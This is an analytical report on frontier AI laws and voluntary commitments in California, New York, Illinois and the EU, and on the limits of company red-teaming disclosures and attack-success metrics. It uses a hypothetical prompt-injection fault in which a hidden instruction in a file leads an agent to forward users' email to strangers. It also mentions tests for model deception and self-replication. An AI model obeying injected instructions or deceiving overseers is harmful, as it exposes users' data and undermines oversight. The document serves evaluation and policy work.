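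California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, puts most of its duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that Executive Order 14110 used. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), such a company must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it approaches ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, what it does about them, and how it uses third parties to assess the risks.

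SB 53 never mentions red teaming. It arguably requires some testing, because a company can't easily assess whether a model has dangerous abilities without trying it. But the company chooses the method, so an overnight benchmark might be enough. The duty also covers only "catastrophic" risks, meaning those that could contribute to a single incident, such as one involving a biological weapon or an autonomous cyberattack, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. Larkfield's inbox fault would probably fall outside it.

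Each company writes its own plan and must follow it once it is published. Larkfield could promise that "external specialists will red-team each new model for two days" and comply by doing exactly that. If its competitor promised ten weeks and stopped after eight, the competitor would have broken the law and could face a penalty of up to $1 million, even though it tested for much longer than Larkfield. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise both companies to promise less.

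Publication, by contrast, discourages weak plans. Journalists, customers and rivals can compare them, and a company that weakens its plan must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Larkfield might be embarrassed to publish "two days", so it would more likely write "appropriate testing", which sounds better and commits it to less.

SB 53 also requires a transparency report by the time of release, a deadline that the White House commitments lacked. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far third parties were involved. Larkfield could write: "External specialists red-teamed the model before release. We concluded that the catastrophic risk was acceptable." Both sentences would be true, but a reader would not learn from them about the two days or the chat window. Smaller frontier developers don't have to summarise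 any tests. Their reports need only include a web address, a way to make contact, the release date, the languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use.

The law bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about compliance with their own plans. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. The penalty clause covers only large developers. The maximum penalty is again $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue.

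The state would have a straightforward case if Larkfield claimed ten weeks of testing after doing two days, provided the state learned the truth. It would be harder to prove that calling those two days "rigorous" was misleading, because there is no agreed standard for rigour. The penalty therefore deters companies from inventing tests much more than from running poor ones. An insider could tell the attorney general what the testing involved, but the law's whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for safety risks, so Larkfield's eight contractors may not qualify. In Europe, contractors can use the AI Office's anonymous channel.

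New York's RAISE Act follows the same design. Large developers must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework, and may not make materially false statements, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists the same seven items for the basic transparency report. Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, and the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A first violation can cost a company up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and later ones up to $3 million instead of $30 million. Even the original $10 million would be a modest sum for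 a company with revenue above $500 million, and $1 million is less than 0.2% of that revenue.

Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York and Illinois have largely copied it. OpenAI has endorsed the shared model as the basis of a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. California's legislature justified the law partly by finding that the major developers already published such frameworks but did not all report enough. On that view, the law mainly improves disclosure by the companies that had been publishing least.

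Some developers now say that publication isn't enough. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that it was time "to go beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation". *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on AI auditing, quotes the passage. Amodei wanted qualified third parties to test the most powerful models and the government to be able to block the release of any that failed.

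### The Illinois audit

An early version of SB 53 would have made large developers hire an auditor every year, but California dropped the requirement before passing the law. Illinois adopted such a requirement when Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, becoming the first state to mandate independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The House had passed the bill by 110 votes to none (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*), and OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported it.

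The audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must also have experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of these models. But the audit clause doesn't stop Larkfield from replacing a critical auditor with a friendlier one the next year, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient.

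The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the section on frameworks and transparency reports, which is modelled on California's. Since that section requires a company to follow its own plan, the auditor has to find out whether Larkfield ran the tests it promised. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for this, including unredacted versions of what the company published. Larkfield may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The act doesn't say whether "materials" include the model itself, so an auditor who wanted to test the model with an email account might have to argue for access.

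The result for Larkfield depends on what its plan promised.

| What Larkfield did | Under the California and New York laws | What the Illinois audit adds |
|---|---|---|
| Promised two days of testing and did two | It complied | The auditor reports compliance |
| Promised "appropriate" testing and did two days | It probably complied, since nobody has defined the word | The auditor must judge whether two days was appropriate |
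| Promised ten weeks and did two days | It broke its plan, but outsiders may never know | The auditor can see this in the records and must report it |
| Did two days and publicly claimed ten weeks | It made a false statement, if the claim concerned catastrophic risk | The auditor can compare the claim with the records |

The audit is most useful in the last two cases, because it makes a broken promise much more likely to come to light. In Larkfield's earlier calculation, the thorough test became worth paying for once the chance of the fault coming to light reached about one half. Suppose that Larkfield's plan promises the thorough test, that breaking the plan costs $1 million, and that a dollar is worth a euro. If the state catches one broken promise in five, that threshold falls only to about 45%. If audits made the penalty certain, it would fall to about 29%. Larkfield could still avoid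 the penalty altogether by promising only two days of testing.

In the second case, an audit could assess the quality of the testing, but the outcome would depend on the auditor's willingness to challenge the company. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Those are well established for company accounts, but a group of business associations that included the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that the system for auditing AI was "virtually non-existent" and had no comprehensive standards. The associations had an interest in avoiding audits, but CSET's workshop also found no agreed best practices for red teaming. Without a standard to cite, an auditor who told Larkfield that two days was too short would be giving an opinion that Larkfield could dispute.

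The law firm Cooley (2026) reads the Illinois law as a move from making companies document how they manage risk to making them demonstrate that their processes work as intended. The difference is small for Larkfield, because its process was intended to take only two days in a chat window and an auditor could confirm that it did.

The public gets a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of the company receiving it. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also get the redacted copy. The report must describe the audit's methods, the company's internal controls and any material deviations from the law, so an outsider may learn more about Larkfield's testing from the auditor than from Larkfield. But the act doesn't give state officials the power to test the model themselves, which the AI Office has.

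#### Proposals that would examine the tests themselves

Anthropic published a more demanding proposal in June 2026, which the California committee's analysis quotes at length. An outside evaluator would get access to the developer's most capable models and its full risk report. The evaluator would then publish a review, stating whether the analysis was rigorous and whether they disagreed with the conclusions. Under this proposal, Larkfield's evaluator could write that two days of testing without an email account was no basis for calling the model safe. The developer would still appoint the evaluator, but Anthropic suggested that public or pooled money could keep evaluators financially independent of any one company.

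The Great American AI Act, a federal bill circulated for comment as a discussion draft the same month, has a similar aim. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed that large developers hire a licensed verifier twice a year to check whether they comply and whether their frameworks are adequate. A federal centre would license the verifiers, set rules on conflicts of interest and discipline verifiers that broke them. Checking adequacy would close the gap in the first row of the table, because a developer could faithfully carry out a two-day plan and still fail.

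### Voluntary outside checks

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two bills intended to build an AI auditing profession before requiring anyone to use it. SB 813 sets up a framework for "independent verification organizations", private bodies that assess the safety of AI systems. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the scheme as voluntary and gives 1 January as its start date. The state's Government Operations Agency will set requirements for these bodies' expertise, methods and independence. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

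SB 813, as amended in June, would have had a seven-member commission write the standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to judge AI in fields from medicine to finance. But Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation that supported the bill, thought its strength was that the state would set the goals and qualified private experts would check whether a system met them.

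An assessor of this kind could examine Larkfield's product rather than its paperwork, and might find the inbox fault. But Larkfield has little reason to ask for an assessment, far less than a company that has done ten weeks of testing. The scheme could still help indirectly, since Illinois auditors will need standards by 2028 and California may have written some by then.

The federal executive order of June 2026 seeks a review of new models, but this too is voluntary, NHPR reported. Government testers, such as those in NIST's testing unit, would not depend on the developer for pay, unlike an auditor the developer hires. If Larkfield declined the review, its own report would remain the only account of the two days.

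The White House accord of 29 September went further on paper. The president and the heads of six technology companies signed an agreement covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord has no legal force, so a signatory would break no law by hiring a lenient auditor or by showing a strict one only the sixty pages. But if Larkfield signed and then announced that an independent auditor had approved its testing for catastrophic risks, when the auditor had only confirmed that a report existed, California's attorney general could sue over the announcement under SB 53.

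## What studies of company disclosures found

The first Illinois audits are not due until 2028, and the Commission keeps the answers to its requests confidential, so outsiders have to rely mainly on what companies chose to publish about their response to calls for red teaming. Wang and colleagues reviewed that material for the White House commitments. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compared the practices of eight developers with the EU's Code of Practice. In both studies, a few large developers disclosed far more than the rest, but they might have done so without any requirement.

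### How the White House signatories scored

Wang and colleagues applied their 30 yes-or-no indicators to all 16 signatories. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that it had met the indicator, so it got no credit for work it hadn't disclosed. The team stopped collecting documents at the end of 2024 and ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

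Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, judging whether each company had shown that it kept its pledge. They gave the same score in 363 cases, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement. But two people who each said yes at random half the time would agree on about half the scores, so 75.6% is only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the pledge's ambiguous wording.

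The average company scored 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the original seven companies, scored lowest, at 13%. The average is slightly inflated because many companies got full marks for watermarking sound and pictures when their flagship model produced neither. Without the four watermarking indicators, it would be about 46%.

The score for red teaming alone was 35%. A company earned the point for internal red teaming if it distinguished its own staff's testing from outsiders' and showed that the staff had covered misuse, societal risks and national security. To earn the point for external red teaming, it had to describe a dedicated, organised exercise, including what the outsiders did. A bug bounty didn't count. The last point required testing on every subject the pledge listed, from biological weapons to self-replication.

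| Companies | Internal | External | Every listed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google, Meta, Nvidia | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | No | No |
| Cohere, Scale AI, Stability AI | No | Yes | No |
| Adobe, Apple, IBM, Inflection, Palantir, Salesforce | No | No | No |

Google missed the last point because its Gemini report did not cover the model's use of tools. Amazon and Meta missed it because they reported no testing of tool use or self-replication. Larkfield's inbox fault is a tool-use fault, so it falls in the area the published reports covered least.

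Wang and colleagues may not have held every company to quite the same standard. When they recorded why they gave Anthropic the last point, they mentioned national security, weapons, and trust and safety, but not tool use or self-replication. The credit may still be right, because they note elsewhere that Anthropic had reported testing whether its model could replicate itself.

Companies published methods more readily than results. Under the sixth commitment, companies promised to report the results of adversarial testing, but only Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI earned the point for doing so. Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta described how they had tested their models but not what the testers found.

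### What a point or a zero can mean

Wang and colleagues used yes-or-no scores to keep the judgements simple, and they acknowledge that this leaves out useful detail. For red teaming, the scores leave out most of what separates a good test from a token one.

Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI each earned the external point solely by taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a DEF CON exercise with 50-minute turns. It took place in August 2023, a month before the four companies signed the pledge. Their points show that they once let outsiders attack a model, which has some value, but signing the pledge can't have caused it.

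If Larkfield published its consultant's sixty-page report, it would probably earn the external point, because the eight contractors took part in an organised exercise and the report describes what they did. That would put it level with Amazon and Microsoft. Its competitor, after ten weeks of testing, would score zero if it published only one sentence saying it had hired outside experts. Inflection scored zero after writing that it had commissioned outside experts to red-team its models but giving no details.

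A score of zero for red teaming seldom meant that a company had done no testing. Of the six companies that scored zero, only Palantir had published nothing on the subject. Adobe and Apple described red teaming but didn't make clear which risks it covered. IBM used staff volunteers and an outside firm, and it earned the point for publishing red-teaming results but none for the red teaming itself.

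Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises and two external ones. Wang and colleagues credit it with both kinds in their appendix, but their charts show zero, which looks like a copying error. Correcting it would raise the red-teaming average from 35% to about 40%. They also recorded "no relevant evidence" that outsiders had red-teamed Amazon's models, although they noted under another indicator that Amazon's technical report mentioned external red teaming. These errors don't change the overall findings, but they are a reason not to give much weight to a one-point difference between two companies.

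Relying on public documents can understate what companies did. Wang and colleagues point out that most of the commitments contain no promise to publish anything, and that a company may have good reasons to keep quiet about its security. Amazon, for example, wrote in an email that the Brennan Center (2025) published that it had tested its Nova models extensively in-house "across a range of threat domains". The email came too late for the study and would have added little, since it gave no numbers. Companies also have less excuse for silence about red teaming than about security, because the signatories promised to publish their red-teaming procedures.

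The same method can also make a company look better than it is. Nobody checked whether the published accounts were true or complete, and a company with a large communications department can write up a modest test very well.

### Accounts from 2024

Journalists who looked at the pledges on their first anniversary could ask questions and consult insiders, which Wang and colleagues had ruled out. Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review wrote to the seven original signatories, and all but Inflection replied. Companies were doing more red teaming and watermarking, according to the Benton Institute's summary of her article, *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* But it was unclear what the commitments had changed, or whether the companies would have done the same without them. Wang and colleagues compared her findings with their own and say the two largely agree.

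In the newsletter Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked developers' safety work, said that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. This sounds much kinder than Wang and colleagues' average of 52% because he judged whether the companies' conduct fitted very loose wording, while they asked whether public documents proved compliance. If just seven person-days of testing can satisfy the pledge, a company can easily comply and still score badly for lack of proof.

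Transformer reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could replicate themselves, which the pledge specifically mentions. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company assessed its models for autonomous hacking, which could be considered a precursor to self-replication. Wang and colleagues later found the same gap at both companies.

The accounts conflict on whether OpenAI's bug bounty covered problems with its models. Transformer said it did not, whereas Wang and colleagues, citing the company's 2023 announcement, said it did. The rules may have changed, or one account may be mistaken.

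The most serious allegation, which Transformer cited from a Washington Post article, was that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o through in one week. An OpenAI whistleblower told the Post that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. The system card's account of more than 100 outside testers could also be true, because their work was separate from the internal testing and continued after the model's first release in May. But someone who read only company documents would learn about the outside testers and not about the reported one-week schedule.

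In 2024, Grant Fergusson of the privacy group EPIC told Transformer that outsiders didn't know the results of companies' red teaming, or exactly what the companies were testing for. More detail has come out since then for at least some developers. (Transformer disclosed that the writer's partner worked at Google DeepMind.)

### Eight developers compared with the Code of Practice

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared the external testing of eight leading models with Appendix 3 of the Code, which asks for independent evaluators with adequate access and time. It drew on published reports and a questionnaire it sent to the companies.

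| Model | Outside testers | Longest access any tester had | Fullest access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | Not stated | An early version of the model |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Nine named organisations | Two to three weeks | A version without training to refuse harmful requests |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Unnamed | Three to five weeks | Safety filters off |
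| Grok-4 (xAI) | Unnamed | More than five weeks | A version without training to refuse |
| GLM-4.6 (Z.ai) | A research academy under China's industry ministry | Not stated | A version without training to refuse |
| Llama 4 (Meta), R1 (DeepSeek), Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |

OpenAI's testing period was shorter than the Code's 20 business days (four weeks), xAI's was longer, and Google's may or may not have reached that length. These are the longest periods, so other testers of the same model may have had less time.

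**Anthropic.** Both outside organisations looked for signs of misalignment, meaning that the model deceives people or pursues aims its developer did not intend. The institute listed no outside test of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could help someone make a weapon. The British institute got access on 22 September 2025, which fits the single week Charnock and colleagues counted. The testers could publish their findings only after Anthropic had reviewed and possibly redacted them.

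**OpenAI.** OpenAI's nine testers, which included government institutes in the United States and Britain, examined a much wider range of risks, such as biological weapons, hacking and attempts to get round the model's safeguards. Testers needed OpenAI's approval to publish work done before release, and OpenAI had the final say over what went into the system card. The testers finished after the model was already in wide use inside the company, too late to prevent any harm it might have done there.

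Google DeepMind's outside testers could choose their own methods, but Google paid them. Its staff then rated how serious the findings were and wrote the reports. Google didn't name the testers, so readers can't ask them whether they agree with the reports.

xAI gave its outside testers the longest access in the comparison and a version of the model that would not refuse requests. As described, this is the best outside testing in the comparison. But xAI did not name the testers, and the information came from its own answers to the questionnaire, so nobody outside the company can confirm it.

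**Z.ai**, a Chinese developer, reported in the questionnaire that testers could send unlimited requests and publish without its approval. The evaluator is part of the state, so it is independent of the company but perhaps not of the government's interests.

The institute wrote "not mentioned" for Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Like a zero from Wang and colleagues, this could mean either that no outsider tested the model or that the company didn't report the testing.

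#### Elicitation

Companies differed more in what they disclosed about elicitation. The Future of Life Institute found descriptions of it from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but none from the other five companies, including xAI and Z.ai.

A test score means little unless the report includes the number of attempts the model was given. In its hacking tests, OpenAI gave GPT-5 twelve attempts at each challenge and counted a success if any of them worked. Google gave its model between 10 and 50 attempts in hacking tests. A model with a 10% chance of solving a challenge on each independent attempt will solve it at least once in twelve attempts about 72% of the time. A company that allowed a single attempt could truthfully report a 10% success rate for the same model.

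Anthropic gave the most useful account because it tied methods to particular tests. For instance, it reported giving the model a code editor and a terminal in tests of its hacking ability, and rewriting prompts after studying failures in tests on weapons. OpenAI also listed further training and better prompting, but its system card didn't specify which evaluations used them, and a company could write such a list after using each method only once.

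#### The 2026 edition

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July with evidence up to 3 June, a panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Six of the indicators make up the risk assessment category, which covers companies' own tests of dangerous abilities, outside testing before release, independent review and bug bounties. In that category, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+, xAI a D−, and Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. The institute put OpenAI slightly ahead of the others, partly for its work with a range of external testers.

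Reviewers thought xAI's evaluations had large gaps, with no data on whether its models could do AI research. xAI also did not return the questionnaire this time, which makes its impressive 2025 answers harder to rely on.

The index measures more than testing, and the institute has strong views. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. This is a reason to treat the overall grades as the judgement of a particular group of critics, but it doesn't make the grades for risk assessment wrong.

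### Reports before and after August 2025

The Article 55 duty began to apply on 2 August 2025. If it improved disclosure, companies should report more about outside testers after that date than before it. Four companies appear in both Wang and colleagues' 2024 scores and the institute's comparison, so a rough check is possible.

OpenAI had described a network of outside experts by the end of 2024, and for GPT-5 it named nine organisations. Anthropic had described work with outside biosecurity experts, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 it named two organisations with a narrower task on a different subject. Google referred to an unnamed group of outside testers both times. Meta had described red teaming by outside experts in 2024, but the institute found no mention of this for Llama 4.

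The release dates weaken even this limited comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 came out in spring 2025, months before the duty applied. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began, so it must have done most of the testing before then. Of the four, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 was clearly finished under the new rule, and its outside testers seem to have had about a week to test it.

Some of the most useful details, such as how long testers had, also appear to come from the institute's questionnaire rather than the companies' published reports. The pessimists predicted that reports under a mandate would still leave out testers' hours and tools. These cases fit that prediction but support it only weakly, because only two models were released after the duty began. The AI Office also couldn't fine anyone until August 2026, so companies had less reason to change in the first year.

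A better comparison would take each company's last report before August 2025 and its first one after, and record from both who the testers were, which version they had, how long they had it and what tools they had. It would do the same for companies that had not signed the Code.

#### Signatories and non-signatories

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, Meta publicly refused to sign, and the Chinese developers did not sign either. In the institute's 2025 comparison, all four companies that had accepted the safety chapter reported some outside testing, but only one of the other four, Z.ai, did. This is weak evidence that the Code made the difference, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4, Llama 4 and R1 all came out before the EU published it.

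The overall safety scores, which run from 0 to 4.3 with 4.0 as an A, can also be compared across both years. Between the July 2025 and 2026 editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, the three full signatories gained 0.15 points on average, while Meta, Z.ai and DeepSeek, which did not sign, gained 0.21. xAI lost 0.58. Mistral, which signed, came last when it entered the index in 2026.

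Companies that signed the Code therefore did not improve faster than those that did not, at least on this measure. This is a little surprising, since one would expect signatories to be companies already planning to improve. However, the institute changed some of its indicators between editions. The scores also cover military use and whistleblowing, among other topics, so a company could have doubled the time it gave outside testers without much effect on its total.

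The evidence that requirements produce documents is slightly better. The Future of Life Institute reported in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller safety frameworks as deadlines in the United States and the EU approached. Some of these frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who makes decisions. Over the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

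### Why these studies can't isolate the effect of a requirement

Companies that sign pledges early tend to be ones that already test. Wang and colleagues gave the July 2023 signatories an average score of 69.0% and the September signatories 42.5%. On the three red-teaming indicators alone, the July group earned 12 of 21 possible points and the September group earned 5 of 24, including 4 from the DEF CON exercise. Both groups had at least 15 months between signing and scoring, so the July group's two extra months probably don't explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the pledge fit the July group's business better.

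Larger firms that build the most advanced models also have more money, more to lose and often an existing testing team. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for those developers, averaged 74.4%, against 39.0% for the other ten. The law firm Slaughter and May noted in its comment on the pledges, *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*, that the original signatories would already red-team their models before release.

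Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and only once, so their scores don't measure the pledge's effect. Measuring the effect would require knowing what these companies did before July 2023 and what similar companies did without signing. The researchers recommend six-month reports partly to show whether companies changed anything because of a pledge.

Even with earlier scores, the effects of other pressures would be hard to separate out. Nine of the 16 companies also signed safety commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The executive order's reporting duty was in force for part of the period. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give the US government's testing institute access to new models before and after release. If a company tested more in late 2024, any of these pressures could be the reason, or the company could have had a new model with more dangerous abilities.

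The quality of a company's disclosure can also change without a matching change in its testing. If Larkfield signed the Code and added "two days, chat window only" to its next report, its disclosure score would rise, although the test was as poor as before. Its competitor might double its testing time and, on a lawyer's advice, publish less about its tests.

The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations could eventually provide a fairer comparison. Models just above and just below it may be almost identical, but the Act presumes systemic risk only for those above. If developers just above the threshold gave outside testers much more time than those just below it, the Act's testing requirement would be the most likely cause. The comparison would fail if the developers who least wanted to test deliberately kept their models below the threshold.

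## Experiments on who tests and how

Company reports can't show what a different test would have found. Researchers can find out by running different tests on the same models, and in several such experiments since 2024, the model that looked safest depended on the test. An older experiment in India changed who hired and paid pollution auditors, and the auditors' reports became far more truthful.

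### Seven red teams and four chatbots

In *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024), Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues measured how easily an attacker could provoke four chatbots into abusive answers about women. They tested Llama-2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B, all small models that anyone can download, using a well-known procedure in which another language model serves as the red team.

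1. They showed the attacking model ten hostile questions about "GROUP people", such as whether GROUP people are useless, and asked it to write more in the same tone.

2. They collected 1,000 questions from each of seven attacking models, replaced "GROUP" with "women" and put every question to all four chatbots.

3. A separate program scored every sentence of each answer for toxicity. An attack succeeded if any sentence scored 0.2 or more.

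Llama3-8B was the worst of the four models at protecting women from abuse across the seven sets of questions, but it looked like the best on the questions that Mistral-7B wrote.

A developer that wanted to release Llama3-8B could therefore have used Mistral-7B as its red team and truthfully reported 1,000 attacks, a published method and the lowest rate of abusive answers among four models. It could have done so without intending to mislead anyone, because Mistral-7B was a reasonable choice. Zollo and colleagues call practices that let a model pass a fairness test but still discriminate in use "d-hacking", short for discrimination hacking, whether or not anyone intended the result.

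A developer could also deliberately try several red teams and publish the most flattering result. Suppose that four models are equally good and that each red team puts one of them first at random. A developer's model then has a 25% chance of coming first with any single team, but about an 87% chance of coming first at least once if the developer tries seven teams. Real red teams don't choose at random, and their results overlap, so 87% is only an illustration. But when a program writes the questions, trying six more teams costs very little.

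None of this would have broken the White House commitments, which ask companies to pay attention to discrimination but let them choose the method. The obvious remedy is to make developers disclose every red-teaming method they tried, including those whose results they would rather omit. Zollo and colleagues recommend using several methods together and publishing the code, the prompts and the attacking models. Their own results support using several methods, since the weakness of Llama3-8B was clear once they looked at all seven sets.

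The experiment used only small models and one group of people, and toxicity is a crude stand-in for discrimination, because a model can treat people unequally in polite language. Another experiment in the paper shows how. The researchers had GPT-4o write 250 CVs for a social worker's job and made four versions of each, with names typical of white, Black, Asian and Hispanic Americans. Five models then summarised all 1,000 CVs. On a standard measure of summary quality, each model's scores for the four groups were within 0.02 of one another, so a developer could have reported equal treatment.

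The researchers then had another model play a hiring manager who read only the summaries. With summaries from Llama-2-7B, the simulated manager invited white candidates to interview about five percentage points more often than Black or Hispanic candidates with identical CVs. With summaries from Gemma-2, the gap was under two points. A real hiring manager might show a different gap, but the experiment shows that a model can pass a common fairness test and still bias the decisions that people base on its output.

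Zollo and colleagues found two more cases in which the test conditions changed the result. When they put hostile questions about gay people to two versions of Gemma-2, the smaller version gave more abusive answers. When the same questions came after a few exchanges about school mathematics or medicine, the larger version was consistently worse. They also tested the image generator Stable Diffusion 3, which lets users set how closely pictures follow familiar images. At a setting of 3, pictures of women from four ethnic groups got similar scores for sexual content. From 7 upwards, pictures of Latina women scored much higher than the others, a difference that a developer testing only at 3 would have missed.

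### Experiments from 2026

*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) describes a similar test of AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. The researchers attacked the agents through the data they read and through the schemas that describe their tools, then ranked the models by how often each kind of attack succeeded. The two rankings put 35 of the 78 pairs of models (44.9%, 95% confidence interval 39.7% to 52.6%) in opposite orders.

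If the two rankings were unrelated, about half the pairs would switch order. Knowing which of two models better resisted one kind of attack therefore barely helped predict which would better resist the other. Larkfield's inbox fault involves the first kind of attack, because the hidden instruction arrives in a file. Larkfield could seriously test attacks through tool descriptions, do better than its rivals, and still forward its users' email to strangers.

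*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight ways of judging harmfulness on identical answers from two models. The choice of judge, and of the score at which an answer counted as harmful, changed the attack success rate and, in one comparison, which model looked more robust. The paper also reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that many had taken their criteria from an earlier dataset or program without stating them. The experiment was small, using two attacks and English prompts from a single dataset.

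A developer can thus influence its result by choosing the attacker, the route of the attack and the judge. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) explains when success rates can be compared. Each rate estimates a quantity that depends on which attacks the testers drew from and what they counted as success. Suppose Larkfield's contractors succeed with 2% of their attacks and its competitor's experts succeed with 20% of theirs. The difference may show only that the experts were better at attacking.

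This is a problem for the "similarly safe" exemption in the EU's Code of Practice, because the company proposes the tests that compare its new model with an older one. If the new model does better on one set of tests and worse on another, the company can choose the set that qualifies it for the exemption and still report accurate scores. However, the Code mostly compares models' capabilities, and capability scores may vary less than attack success rates.

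### How many probes a test needs

These experiments changed the method of testing. Simple probability shows the effect of changing the amount. Suppose a fault appears in a fraction *p* of all attempts to provoke it, and testers make *n* independent attempts, or probes. The chance that they see the fault at least once is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each probe independently has probability *p* of triggering a fault, the chance that all *n* probes miss it is (1 − p)^n. When one probe in 1,000 triggers the fault, 100 probes have a 9.5% chance of finding it and 5,000 have a 99.3% chance.

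| The fault appears once in | 100 probes | 1,000 probes | 5,000 probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 probes | 63.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 probes | 9.5% | 63.2% | 99.3% |
| 10,000 probes | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39.3% |
| 100,000 probes | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

If a fault appears once in 1,000 attempts and users make a million such attempts in a month, it will appear about 1,000 times.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this arithmetic to the collections of prompts that developers commonly use. AdvBench, one of the best known, has 520. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 times would have a 59.4% chance of giving none across all 520. Reducing that chance below 5% would take 2,995 prompts. For a fault that appears once in 100 times, 299 prompts would meet the same standard, so AdvBench is large enough. Kaur concludes that tests of this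 size are adequate for common harms and far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

If 520 independent probes find nothing, a company can still say with 95% confidence that the fault appears in fewer than about 1 in 174 attempts. Larkfield could report this at no extra cost, though its managers might prefer to say "no harmful outputs were found".

#### When probes are not independent

The formula assumes that each probe gives a fresh chance of finding the fault. Real tests can break this assumption in several ways, most of which make a test look more thorough than it was.

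**Related prompts.** Testers often write a few prompts and then reword them. If the model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others, so each rewording adds little information. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of probes by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of probes in each family of reworded prompts and ρ measures how alike the results within a family are. In Kaur's example, families of 25 with ρ = 0.1 mean dividing by 3.4. Under this rough correction, 5,000 probes count as about 1,470 independent ones, and the chance of finding the one-in-1,000 fault falls from 99.3% to 77%.

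Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced an answer more harmful than a fixed refusal. The company collected five answers to each prompt, but the resulting 1,640 answers are not independent trials. Because Anthropic counted how many prompts produced harmful answers, not how many answers were harmful, Kaur could not work out how often a user would receive a harmful answer.

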